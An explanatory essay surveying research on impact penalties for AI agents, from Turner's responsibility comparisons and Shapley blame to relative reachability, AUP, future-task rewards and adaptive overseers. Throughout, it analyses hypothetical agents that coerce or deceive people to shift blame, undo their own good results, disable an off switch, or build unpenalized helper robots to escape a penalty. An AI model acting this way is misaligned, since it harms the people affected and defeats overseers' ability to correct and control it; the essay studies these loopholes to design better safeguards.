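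The resident decided to have cake, but the comparison attributes the whole difference to the robot because the tea came first. *Low impact* describes an extreme form of the same incentive. An AI that has to keep the world close to one in which it did nothing might alter its programmers so that they act as they would have in that world.

Turner raised this objection when a commenter suggested inaction as the point of comparison. He replied that people want to be free to respond to the agent, not only to do what they would have done without it, and that restricting their autonomy is itself a side effect.

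The better argument for Turner's diagnosis is that the rise from 0.2 to 0.9 would be the same whether the resident saw the tea and wanted cake or the robot nagged them into eating it. A designer who wants to penalize the robot only for nagging needs a model that represents the resident's decision separately from the robot's influence on it. Turner proposed modeling people as players and penalizing the agent only for its own effects.

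## Counting people as decision-makers when assigning responsibility (from 2018)

A designer who wants to penalize an agent only for its own effects has to define which effects those are. In an essay on clinginess, Turner tries to define them using a stochastic game with two players, a machine M and a human H, who can also stand for everyone else. Either player can always choose to do nothing.

Turner writes effects(π_H, π_M) for the set of side effects, immediate or delayed, that would occur if H followed the policy π_H and M followed π_M. In the formulas below, ∅ in place of a policy means doing nothing, and A − B means the effects in A that are not in B.

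Turner assumed that M, besides having perfect foresight, knew who all the decision-makers were and had a good way of dividing the world into objects. He doubted that a real system could reliably identify every decision-maker, but he wanted to see how far an agent with unlimited knowledge would get.

### Turner's three comparisons

In the simplest game, each player acts once. Turner's example is a panel with two buttons, one labelled "Raze city for .001 utility" and the other "Don't". M pays for whatever would not have happened if it had done nothing:

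effects(π_H, π_M) − effects(π_H, ∅)

Under this *do-nothing comparison*, if M presses the first button, it is responsible for all the damage to the city, including any that appears years later. The comparison works here because the game ends before H can respond.

Turner then lets both players act many times and see each other's actions, but their options and the results of those options stay fixed. The robot that brings tea is in this position. The do-nothing comparison charges it for making the resident more likely to eat the cake, so it hides the cake. Turner's repair, which leaves H free to respond, removes M's actions from the comparison but keeps H's reactions to them:

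effects(π_H, π_M) − effects(π_H | π_M, ∅)

Here π_H | π_M means the actions H would choose after seeing M carry out its policy. In the tea example, we imagine a resident who behaves as if the tea had arrived, although it never did. They eat the cake with probability 0.9 in both cases, so the robot is not penalized for their reaction. Leaving the cake on the table is now worth 10 points, while hiding it is worth at most 9 because moving it loses a point.

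This *replay comparison* fails when M's action gives H a new option. Suppose M pushes a vase to the left, bringing it within H's reach, and H then decides to break it. If we replay H's actions without M's push, H swings at an empty spot and the vase survives, so M is again held responsible for H's decision.

Turner's final repair compares M's plan with itself, one step at a time. Let π[t] mean following a policy for t steps and doing nothing afterwards. One way to write the comparison for step t is

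D_t = effects(π_H[t], π_M[t]) − effects(π_H[t], π_M[t − 1])

Both terms include everything M and H did before step t, so they differ only in M's action at that step. M's push at step 1 adds "vase moved" to D₁. At step 2, H can reach the vase and breaks it in both simulations, so D₂ is empty and M is not penalized for the breakage.

Adding up these differences would still charge M for things that never happen. Suppose M pushes a vase off a table and then catches it. If M stopped after the push, the vase would break, so the breakage appears in D₁ even though M's next action prevents it. Turner therefore keeps only the effects that also occur under the full plan:

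effects(π_H, π_M) ∩ (D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ D_T)

where T is the number of steps. The number of simulations grows with T but not with the number of people, so a crowded building is no harder than an empty one. Turner also argues that M can't hide its own damage behind a disaster that was coming anyway. If an asteroid is about to hit, M escapes the penalty only for doing the same thing to the same objects at the same moment.

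### Getting people to cause the effect

The *step-by-step comparison* gives M no reason to stop H from breaking a vase. But it also does not penalize M for getting H to break one, a loophole Turner calls scapegoating.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel and loses 5 if a vase is broken, and a vase blocks the hallway. Going through the garden instead loses 2 points for the extra time, so the robot earns 8 that way and 5 if it breaks the vase. It could also threaten to lock the resident out unless they smash the vase. If the penalty includes people's reactions to the robot, the threat earns only 5, so the robot goes through the garden. Otherwise the threat earns 10, and the robot makes it.

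The tea and parcel examples need opposite rules. The robot hides the cake if the penalty includes people's reactions, and threatens the resident if it doesn't. Turner describes this as a continuum. At one end, the agent takes responsibility for everything and has a reason to deprive people of their autonomy. At the other, the designer has to assume that people are incorruptible. He later pointed out that scapegoating is possible only if the penalty assigns credit and singles out some things in the world as agents, so the loophole comes with treating people as decision-makers.

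The step-by-step comparison meets Demski's demand that a safeguard should not make a well-behaved AI behave badly. Turner thought an agent with good goals would keep them and protect objects from other people only as far as its own plan required. But designers want an impact penalty mainly in case the agent's goals are bad, and an agent with bad goals can use the loophole.

To close it, the designer would have to distinguish coercion, such as M forcing H at gunpoint to break a vase, from an ordinary reaction, such as H deciding to break the vase for their own reasons after M does something. Turner asked how to do this without a value judgement, and he had no answer. An impact penalty is a precaution in case designers fail to teach the agent human values, so he didn't want the penalty to depend on those same values. Penalizing the elimination of people would not be enough, because other kinds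 of coercion would remain available. When a commenter suggested a measure that learns to rate manipulation as a large impact, Turner replied that the hard part is defining manipulation, because ideas like free will depend heavily on values.

### Objections to the trade-off

Krakovna agreed that an incentive to act through people could be very bad, but she doubted that a penalty that included people's reactions would have to lead the agent to restrain them. Putting people in stasis is itself a large effect, so the penalty might instead lead the agent to avoid undue influence on them.

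Turner answered that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without creating a strong incentive for *offsetting*, in which an agent brings the world back to the baseline by undoing the good result of its task. He considered penalizing every departure from the baseline of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This would penalize the agent for keeping the world static, but it would also push the agent to make the world follow one particular history. Krakovna gave the example of an agent that deflects an asteroid. The people it saves go on to do things they would otherwise not have been alive to do. Each of these things is a departure from the baseline, so the agent has an absurd incentive to undo the rescue.

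Even the meaning of "doing nothing" is unclear. Turner noted that if an AI did nothing, its makers would probably conclude that the design had failed and try another. The baseline would then contain a different AI, which might be making a similar comparison.

Krakovna also objected that the method might miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will break it several steps later, each later comparison starts with the vase already on the belt, so the breakage might never count. Turner replied that he had failed to say that both simulations for each step run indefinitely. The comparison for the step in which the agent puts the vase on the belt therefore includes the breakage. He granted that predicting long chains of consequences is a lot to ask, but said he had wanted to start by finding a solution that assumed unlimited knowledge.

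His reply works for belts but not for people. In D_t, the belt keeps running after step t, while H stops acting. An agent is therefore penalized if it sets a vase on a belt and the vase breaks, but not if it talks somebody into breaking the vase tomorrow. We want that exemption when the person made up their own mind, but not when the agent tricked them.

By the end of the essay, Turner had become slightly more pessimistic about finding a concise solution. He guessed that a better one, if it existed, would either limit what the players know at each step of the comparison or use some equivalent of the Shapley value.

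### Dividing the loss

The *Shapley value* is a rule from game theory for dividing a total among the people who produced it together. Each person's share is the average change in the total when they join, taken over every order in which the people could join one at a time.

Suppose a vase worth 10 breaks only if the agent moves it and a person then knocks it. If we add the agent first, it changes the loss by 0 and the person then changes it by 10. If we add the person first, the figures are reversed. The average is 5 each. In general, the share of player i is

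φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of players, v(S) is the loss when only the players in S act, and the sum covers every group S that does not contain i. For the agent, S is either empty or contains only the person. Both groups have a weight of ½, so its share is ½ · 0 + ½ · 10 = 5.

| Way of assigning the loss of 10 | Agent pays | Person would pay under the same rule |
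|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing comparison | 10 | 10 |
| Step-by-step comparison | 0 | 10 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 |

The do-nothing comparison assigns 20 points of blame for a loss of 10. Shapley values always add up to the loss and do not depend on who acted last.

It also gives better results in both of the earlier examples. When the tea makes the resident want cake, the robot's penalty falls from 3.5 to 1.75. Leaving the cake is then worth 8.25, while hiding it is still worth 8 if the robot alone bears the penalty for hiding it, so the robot leaves the cake. In the hallway, the threat now has a penalty of 2.5 and is worth 7.5, so the robot takes the garden route, which is worth 8.

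These results depend on the numbers. If the time penalty for the garden route were 3 points, the robot would threaten the resident. An agent can also reduce its share of the loss by involving more people. If breaking the vase requires the robot and four others, each is assigned a fifth of the loss, so the robot's penalty falls from 5 to 1. Splitting the loss weakens the agent's reasons for restraint and for scapegoating, but doesn't remove either.

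### How much it hurts to refuse

The calculation so far counts only broken vases, so it treats a threat like any other prompt. A broader measure of loss can distinguish threats from other prompts. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) calculates how much better the outcome would have been if some players had acted as well as possible while the others acted as they actually did. The outcome is the total reward for the whole group, which can account for harm to people as well as damage to vases.

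In the ordinary case, either the agent or the person could have saved the vase at no cost, so they again get 5 each. Now suppose the agent threatens the person, who would suffer a harm of r by refusing. As long as r is below 10, the person's best option is to refuse, which would improve the outcome by only 10 − r. The agent alone could improve it by the full 10 by not making the threat. The shares are then

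agent: 5 + r/2  person: 5 − r/2

If refusing would cause a harm of 4, the agent's share is 7. If refusing would cause a harm of 10 or more, as it would at gunpoint, breaking the vase is the best the person can do, so the agent takes all the blame.

This partly answers Turner's question. A designer can separate coercion from an ordinary reaction without a theory of free will, by asking how bad refusing would have been. But r is a value judgement that the designer has to make for every kind of pressure an agent might apply. The method also misses deception. If the robot tells the resident that the vase is a worthless copy, refusing to smash it would do no harm, so r is 0 and the resident gets half the blame for believing the robot.

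### When doing better increases the blame

The Shapley value has a more serious fault as a penalty. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that a player can do better while everyone else behaves the same, and still receive more blame.

Suppose a resident tends to forget the pan while cooking dinner. A robot can either do the laundry, worth 6, or watch the stove and save the dinner, worth 8.

| Total value | Resident remembers the pan | Resident forgets the pan |
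|---|---|---|
| Robot does the laundry | 14 | 6 |
| Robot minds the stove | 8 | 8 |

The resident forgets, so minding the stove is better. With two players, the robot's Shapley share of the blame is the average of what it could add by changing its own behaviour and what it could add if the resident were also doing their best. When it does the laundry, these amounts are 2 and 0, so its blame is 1. When it minds the stove, they are 0 and 6, so its blame is 3. A robot that only minimised its blame would therefore do the laundry and let the pan burn.

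The result makes some sense, because by minding the stove, the robot plans around the resident's forgetfulness and gives up the chance of the best outcome. A designer who cares about autonomy might like a penalty that discourages this, but nobody would want the penalty to lead to burnt pans.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested for this fault in a grid world where two programs control the same figure. One chooses the moves but sometimes misjudges which squares are dangerous. The other can override it, at a penalty, and plans its overrides using a model of the first program's behaviour. The experimenters varied the accuracy of this model. A sound method should give the overriding program the least blame when its model is accurate, but the Shapley value did not. The setting closely resembles an assistant deciding when to take over from a person, although neither player was human.

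A simpler method passed the test. It assigns each player blame equal to how much they could have improved the outcome on their own. But when either of two players could have saved a vase worth 10, this method assigns each of them 10 units of blame. If both knock the vase at the same moment and either blow would have broken it, neither could have saved it alone, so the method assigns no blame to either player.

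The problem is not specific to these two methods. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can meet all of the following conditions:

- The blame adds up to the whole loss.
- Players who contribute equally get equal blame.
- A player who makes no difference gets no blame.
- A player never gets more blame for doing better while the others' behaviour stays the same.

The paper's own proposal, *average participation*, drops the requirement that blame add up to the whole loss. For every possible group of players, it takes the improvement that group could have made and divides it equally among the members who matter. It then averages over all groups. In the kitchen example, this correctly gives the robot more blame for doing the laundry (2) than for minding the stove (1). But when the robot minds the stove, the two players together are blamed for only 2 of the 6 points by which the outcome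 falls short. The method also guarantees the last condition only for changes that leave the same set of players able to make a difference.

A real agent also has to estimate how people behave. In the experiments, calculating the Shapley value from a single estimate usually gave a player too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest assigning each player the lowest blame consistent with what is known. They take this from the legal principle that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. The principle is appealing for people, but less so for a household robot, whose penalty would shrink as uncertainty about the residents grew.

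### Assigning blame among robots

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) uses blame to change how robots behave. In one simulation, robots carry shelves through a warehouse. One robot in a narrow corridor is harmless, but several with large shelves block human workers. Each robot first plans its own task. A central monitor then calculates the penalty for their combined plans and divides it among them, and the robots plan again, taking their shares into account.

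Rustagi and Saisubramanian rejected the Shapley value partly because computing it requires considering every combination of robots, which means 4 combinations for two robots and about 33 million for 25. A household of four people and one agent has only 32, so this is less of an obstacle at home. Their method, RECON, instead measures how far each robot could have reduced the penalty by changing something relevant to the side effect, such as the size of its shelf. Moving a robot elsewhere in the corridor does not count, because that would not show whether its shelf was the problem.

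For each robot, RECON calculates

b_i = ½ · [ R_max + (R − R_i) ]

where R is the present penalty, R_i is the lowest penalty that robot i could have achieved by its own changes, and R_max is the highest penalty possible. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) RECON then divides R in proportion to these numbers. Suppose R is 6 and R_max is 10. If one robot could have reduced the penalty to 2 and the other could have done nothing about it, their numbers are 7 and 5, and they pay 3.5 and 2.5. The robot that could do nothing still pays a substantial share, which breaks Triantafyllou and colleagues' rule that a player who makes no difference should get no blame.

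RECON nevertheless reduced side effects more than the other methods in all three simulated settings. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also tested it on two small wheeled robots making deliveries, on a map where the robots could not avoid every side effect.

| Method, with two real robots | Share of states with a side effect |
|---|---|
| Each robot plans only its own task | 40.3% |
| Blame based on what changes when one robot's contribution changes | 38.9% |
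| Each robot treats the other as part of the environment | 46.8% |
| RECON, extended to unfamiliar situations | 10.3% |

Treating the other robot as part of the environment did worse than ignoring side effects. Rustagi and Saisubramanian explain that the joint penalty is smaller when there are fewer robots, which made each robot less careful. The result is weak evidence for Turner's diagnosis, since the test involved only two robots and the researchers adapted the rival methods themselves.

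The human workers in the warehouse are not players in this game. The model includes them only as people the robots inconvenience, and the monitor has to know in advance how much each blocked corridor matters. The model also assumes that a robot's actions never affect what another robot does next. No robot can threaten, persuade or even prompt another, so we can't tell from RECON's results whether it would prevent scapegoating. The robots also reduce side effects only where this does not make their tasks go worse, so a corridor stays blocked if the quickest delivery requires it, however many people are waiting.

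## Which baseline and measure of change avoid interference (from 2018)

Krakovna and colleagues looked for an impact penalty that doesn't require the designer to list the players, as dividing blame does. They split the penalty into two choices, the baseline and the measure of how far the present state deviates from it, and tested which combinations lead an agent to interfere with people. The penalty is β · d(s_t; s′_t), where β is its weight, d is the measure of deviation, s_t is the present state and s′_t is the baseline state.

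### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines:

- The *starting-state baseline* is the world as the agent found it.
- The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing at the last step, but everything it really did before that.

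Suppose a robot starts work at noon and has just closed a window at 12:10. The first baseline is the house at noon. The second is the house at 12:10 if the robot had stood still since noon. The third is the house at 12:10 if the robot had done everything it did except close the window.

The third baseline resembles Turner's step-by-step comparison, but it doesn't model people as separate agents. Its forecast includes their behavior in the same way it includes the weather, so this baseline, like the other two, treats people as objects.

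### Three measures of change

Whitelisting compared what had become of each object. The new measures instead compare what the agent could still bring about. They start from the *reachability* of a state y from a state x:

R(x; y) = max E[ γ^N ]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and the maximum is over all its policies. If γ is 0.9 and y is two steps away, the reachability is 0.81. If the agent can never get to y, the reachability is 0. Setting γ to 1 ignores distance, so only irreversible changes count.

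*Unreachability* measures how hard it would be to return to the baseline:

d_UR = 1 − R(s_t; s′_t)

*Relative reachability* covers every possible state s. It is the average amount of reachability the agent has lost compared with the baseline:

d_RR = (1/|S|) Σ max( R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0 )

Here |S| is the number of states, and the zero means that gains in one place don't make up for losses in another.

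*Attainable utility* replaces states with goals. The designer picks a set 𝓡 of reward functions, and V_r(s) is the most reward the agent could collect under reward function r if it started from s:

d_AU = (1/|𝓡|) Σ |V_r(s′_t) − V_r(s_t)|

The vertical bars mean that gains count as much as losses.

Krakovna and colleagues consider a world with two vases, which has four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With γ at 1, breaking the first vase puts two of the four states out of reach, so the relative reachability penalty is 0.5. Breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. The unreachability penalty is 1 in both cases, because the agent can't get back to two intact vases, so it gives an agent that has broken one vase no further reason to spare the other.

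Relative reachability only partly fixes this. Each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so the tenth adds only about 0.001 to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, which could help, but somebody would have to supply the weights.

### Food, a vase and a box

They tested the combinations in small grid worlds. In the first, called Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty usually left the dish alone, since it had no reason to knock it off, and scored 0.8 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is knocking the dish off.

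With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability scored 0. Suppose the agent can reach all ten of the world's states at the start. If the person eats the dish, the agent can still reach two of them. If the agent takes the dish off the belt, it can still reach four. The penalty is 0.8 for letting the person eat and 0.6 for taking the dish, so the agent takes it. Attainable utility also scored 0 with this baseline, because many goals become impossible once the dish is eaten.

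The agent with the unreachability penalty left the food alone only because the penalty never varied. The agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum of 1 and doesn't affect its choices. The same agent would have no reason to avoid breaking a vase in the restaurant.

With either inaction baseline, the person also eats the dish in the baseline, so leaving the food alone has a penalty of zero, the lowest possible. Every measure scored close to 1.

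The second world, Vase, tests for offsetting. A vase on a belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so after the rescue the world differs from the baseline at every remaining step. Suppose the penalty for this difference is 1 point per step and 15 steps remain. The agent keeps its 50 points even if the vase breaks later, so it can avoid most of the 15-point penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Most versions of the penalty led the agent to do this. A household agent rewarded for saving dinner from burning would have the same reason to burn it afterwards.

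The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset. It penalizes the rescue once, at the step when the agent earns the reward, and from then on the intact vase is part of the baseline. One version of relative reachability also avoided offsetting with the ordinary inaction baseline. This version ignored distance and counted only losses of reachability. The agent could still put the vase back, so the rescue did not count as a loss.

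In the third world, DeepMind's box test, the agent can push a box to the side or into a corner. It can't restore the exact starting state after either push, because even if it pushes the box back, it ends up on the other side of it. Unreachability is therefore 1 for both pushes, and the agent using that measure took the shorter route and left the box stuck in the corner. The other two measures penalise the corner push more, because it puts more states out of reach.

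| Penalty in Krakovna and colleagues' tests | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Unreachability, starting state | Like no penalty | Good | 0 |
| Relative reachability or attainable utility, starting state | 0 | Good | Near 1 |
| Relative reachability or attainable utility, inaction | Near 1 | Offsetting in most versions | Near 1 |
| Unreachability, stepwise inaction | Near 1 | Good | 0 |
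| Relative reachability or attainable utility, stepwise inaction | Near 1 | Good | Near 1 |

The failures here are more convincing than the successes because the penalties were tuned with information a real designer would not have. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of its weight, β, and kept the one that scored best on a measure of what the designer really wanted. When the agent with the relative reachability penalty took the food, it did so even at the best of the eight values.

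Another test gave the agent a way to disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it also counted gains. This is a reason to count gains, since an off switch is one way for a person to overrule the agent. But counting gains also gives the agent a reason to avoid changes people would welcome.

The person in Sushi never reacts to the agent, so the test leaves out the harder problem of the robot that brings tea and hides the cake. The stepwise baseline doesn't solve that problem, because the robot can hide the cake first. The tea then no longer changes whether anyone eats the cake, so hiding the cake still scores 8 and leaving it scores 6.5.

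### Damage that comes later

The stepwise baseline by itself misses delayed damage, as Krakovna feared Turner's comparison would. The usual remedy resembles Turner's reply to her. The penalty compares two *inaction rollouts*, which are forecasts of what happens if the agent does nothing from now on, one from the present state and one from the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues replace each value V(s) with a weighted average over the rollout:

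RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [ V(s) + γV(s¹) + γ²V(s²) + … ]

where s¹ and s² are the states after one and two steps of doing nothing. If γ is 0.9 and the vase has a value of 1 until it breaks, the penalty for a vase that breaks after two steps is 0.81. For one that breaks after 20 steps it is only 0.12.

Rollouts can fail to give an agent a reason to prevent damage it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, even if it then closes the door behind it. At the next step, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. A measure that penalizes gains as well as losses even adds a penalty for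 closing the door.

The 2020 paper therefore recommends the ordinary inaction baseline, in which the agent never opens the door and the vase survives. This baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door after opening it, but also a reason to put a rescued vase back on a belt. In both cases, the agent undoes a result of its own earlier action to return the world to the baseline. We want it to undo the damage but leave the rescue in place. Neither baseline distinguishes these cases, because the difference lies in what people want.

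### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli built a complete method on attainable utility in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). They expected designers to get an agent's objective wrong at first and correct it later. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), points out that this correction is futile if the agent has already made the right objective impossible to achieve. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) therefore penalizes the agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals.

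Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the agent's reward as

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/|𝓡|) Σ |Q_r(s, a) − Q_r(s, ∅)|

Here R is the task reward and λ is the penalty weight. Q_r(s, a) is the reward the agent could collect for another goal r if it took action a now and then pursued r as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing at this step, so the baseline is stepwise.

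Suppose the designer picks two such goals, arranging flowers in a vase and making a mosaic from broken pottery. If the agent does nothing, it could earn 8 for flowers and 1 for a mosaic. If it breaks the vase, it could earn 0 and 5. The average change is (8 + 4)/2 = 6, so with λ at 0.5 the penalty is 0.5 × 6 = 3. The penalty includes the gain in the mosaic goal because an agent that can suddenly do much better at many goals has gained power, which may also be dangerous.

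In small grid worlds, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli found that the other goals could be randomly generated and still make the agent careful. This may be because large disruptions affect almost any goal.

The 2020 paper tested AUP in SafeLife, a much larger world introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) to measure side effects. SafeLife follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red ones. Green patterns don't affect its reward, but many are so fragile that a careless agent destroys them. The side-effect score compares the green cells with those that would exist if the agent had done nothing. Agents that Wainwright and Eckersley trained only for reward did their tasks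 well but caused large side effects.

Turner and colleagues used only one auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. That number became the reward for the auxiliary goal, although nobody had given it a meaning. The agent then spent a million steps learning how its actions affected this goal, and it spent the rest of its training on the real task with the penalty.

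| SafeLife task | Side effects with AUP, compared with no penalty | Task reward with AUP, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in a still world | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Turner and colleagues also tried a cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state. It reduced side effects more than AUP did in two of the still worlds, but the agent earned less reward. The starting-state baseline failed again when something other than the agent was changing the world. The agent wandered about and usually earned nothing in the world where new cells appeared at random.

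The AUP results are good for such an uninformative goal, but it is unclear why the method worked. Turner and colleagues were surprised that four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than one, since more goals should give better protection. When they replaced the trained compression with a random one, side effects on the removal task were no lower than with no penalty. They also tested each agent on the levels it had trained on. SafeLife contains no people or other agents, so the results can't show whether AUP avoids interfering with anyone's decisions.

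### Rewarding the agent for future tasks

The future-task paper starts from a reason to care about side effects, which is that people will want the agent to do other things later. If it breaks the vase today, it can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The agent therefore gets an extra reward for being able to do a possible next task:

r_aux(s) = β · D · Σ F(i) · V_i(s), summed over the possible tasks i

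F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and V_i(s) is the reachability of that task's goal from state s. D is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before then. Krakovna and colleagues treat every state as an equally likely goal.

This basic method leads to interference, because once food is eaten, it can't be used for any future task that needs it. The paper's exact test for this fault sets the reward for the current task to zero, leaving only the extra reward. The agent has an *interference incentive* if some policy then earns more than the baseline policy (such as doing nothing).

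In the simplest case the world has two states, a full dish and an empty one. If the agent does nothing, the dish becomes empty and stays empty, but the agent can also keep it full. Keeping it full earns more when

F(full) > (1 − γ) · F(empty)

If γ is 0.9, the agent has a reason to withhold the food unless future tasks are at least ten times as likely to need an empty dish as a full one.

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary *reference agent*, which starts from the inaction baseline and attempts the same future task. The real agent gets credit only when both have reached the goal. In a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result, the value of a future task becomes

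min( V_i(s), V_i(s′) )

Suppose the agent has taken the dish and could serve it in two steps, which would be worth 0.81. In the reference agent's case, the person has already eaten the dish, so the value for this task is 0. The agent receives the smaller of the two values, so it earns nothing by taking the dish. Krakovna and colleagues prove that under this rule, no policy can beat the baseline policy in deterministic worlds.

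They tested the method in Sushi, in the Box world, and in puzzles where boxes stood between the agent and some coins. The table gives the average number of faults per episode.

| Method | Interference in Sushi | Side effects in Box | Side effects with two boxes and two coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reward for being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
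| Future tasks with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural network estimate, no reference agent | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Neural network estimate with reference agent | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

These successes are better evidence than those from 2018. For the exact method, Krakovna and colleagues set β to the highest value that still let the agent finish its task, and a designer can choose β this way without using a hidden measure of good behaviour. But the exact method ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network could handle that puzzle and averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward.

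The proof does not cover random events, and people are hard to predict. Suppose the diner in Sushi eats the dish with probability 0.3, and the next task is equally likely to need a full dish or an empty one. The diner in the reference agent's world decides independently of the real diner. If the agent leaves the dish alone, both dishes are full with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are empty with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the chance that both suit the next task is 0.29. If the agent takes the dish and keeps it, its own dish is always full and the reference agent's is full with probability 0.7, which raises that chance to 0.35 and gives the agent an incentive to interfere again. Krakovna and colleagues left the random case to future work.

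Offsetting probably also remains a problem. In deterministic worlds, the method creates the same incentives as discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline, which led the agent to put the vase back on the belt in the 2018 tests. The 2020 test worlds contained no rescue the agent could undo.

### Helpers, idle drivers and dust

Stuart Armstrong raised an objection to any penalty based on what the agent itself can do. The agent could build a second robot, or *sub-agent*, that pursues the same task with no penalty. With the stepwise baseline, the sub-agent's later actions would happen even if the first agent did nothing, so the first agent is penalized only for building it.

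A rollout would include the helper's later actions, but the penalty counts them only as far as they change what the first agent could achieve. The helper can keep that constant, and the penalty then stays small however much the helper changes the world. If having a helper would otherwise give the first agent more power, the helper can offset the gain by ignoring the first agent's orders or physically holding it back. This resembles scapegoating, except that the first agent builds the helper.

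The later tests don't resolve the objection, because the agent in them can't build a helper agent. The ordinary inaction baseline would at least remain a world without the helper. But reachability and attainable utility would measure only the first agent's abilities, so the helper could still manipulate them.

Another difficulty is deciding what counts as doing nothing. If a driving agent does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out in the 2018 paper that the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley give a worse case, in which the agent lets go of the wheel because that seems least disruptive. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is specific to driving, and the aim was a penalty that works for any task. The 2020 paper assumes that the designer supplies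 a suitable baseline policy.

Relative reachability also penalizes physical changes that nobody cares about, because it gives every state the same weight. In a real house, a full description of the state would include the position of every speck of dust. A single footstep would put countless exact arrangements of that dust out of reach, and breaking the vase would hardly matter by comparison.

The 2018 paper includes a version that gives the agent partial credit for reaching a similar state. A room with the vase intact and the dust elsewhere would then count as nearly the same room. But the designer has to define similarity, which brings back the earlier problem of how to describe a spinning fan. AUP avoids listing states, but its results in SafeLife also depended on how the network compressed the agent's observations. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights or the likely future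 tasks from human feedback. This would probably help, but it would make the penalty depend on human values, a dependence researchers had hoped to avoid.

Later work has made more progress in reducing the need for a simulator. The 2018 tests used a perfect model of the world to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues instead had the agent record what happened when it did nothing, and assume no change in situations where it had never tried this. The results were similar. In SafeLife, an agent using AUP also learned the value of doing nothing from experience. This is harder in a kitchen, where the agent would sometimes have to let a burning pan burn to learn what happens.

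Progress towards real environments has been slow. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), which proposed another method for SafeLife, described most earlier research as limited to simple grid worlds. Osogami (2025) similarly argued in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that impact measures need an agent that can observe the state of the world, which is impractical in complex, open-ended settings.

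### Overseers instead of goals

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP for agents based on language models. They replaced its auxiliary goals with *overseers*, which can be any programs that give an action a score. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious fallback action a₀:

Δ(s, a) = Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|, summed over the overseers i

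The agent takes the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is. The method needs scores only for the available actions, so it doesn't need a simulator or a list of states.

It also adjusts λ as the agent works. After each action, a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 records how much harm the action did, and the weight changes by

λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − α)

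where α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustment. If both are 0.1, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore holds steady when one action in ten is harmful. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss settles at or below α in the long run, provided that the fallback never does harm, the overseers score every other action differently from it, and the method can observe each loss.

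They compared this with ordinary AUP in a grid world where an agent had to reach a goal without harming animals, which were common in summer and scarce in winter. With a fixed λ of 0.2, the AUP agent once waited 33 steps in a row during a 70-step winter run. The longest wait with an adjustable weight was 12 steps. In summer, the agent with the adjustable weight waited less and did less harm than the AUP agent, with a harm score of 61 compared with 88. In winter it did more harm, 55 compared with 19, because it moved more. Over longer runs with nearly equal rates of harmful steps, it earned a reward of 70 compared with 62.

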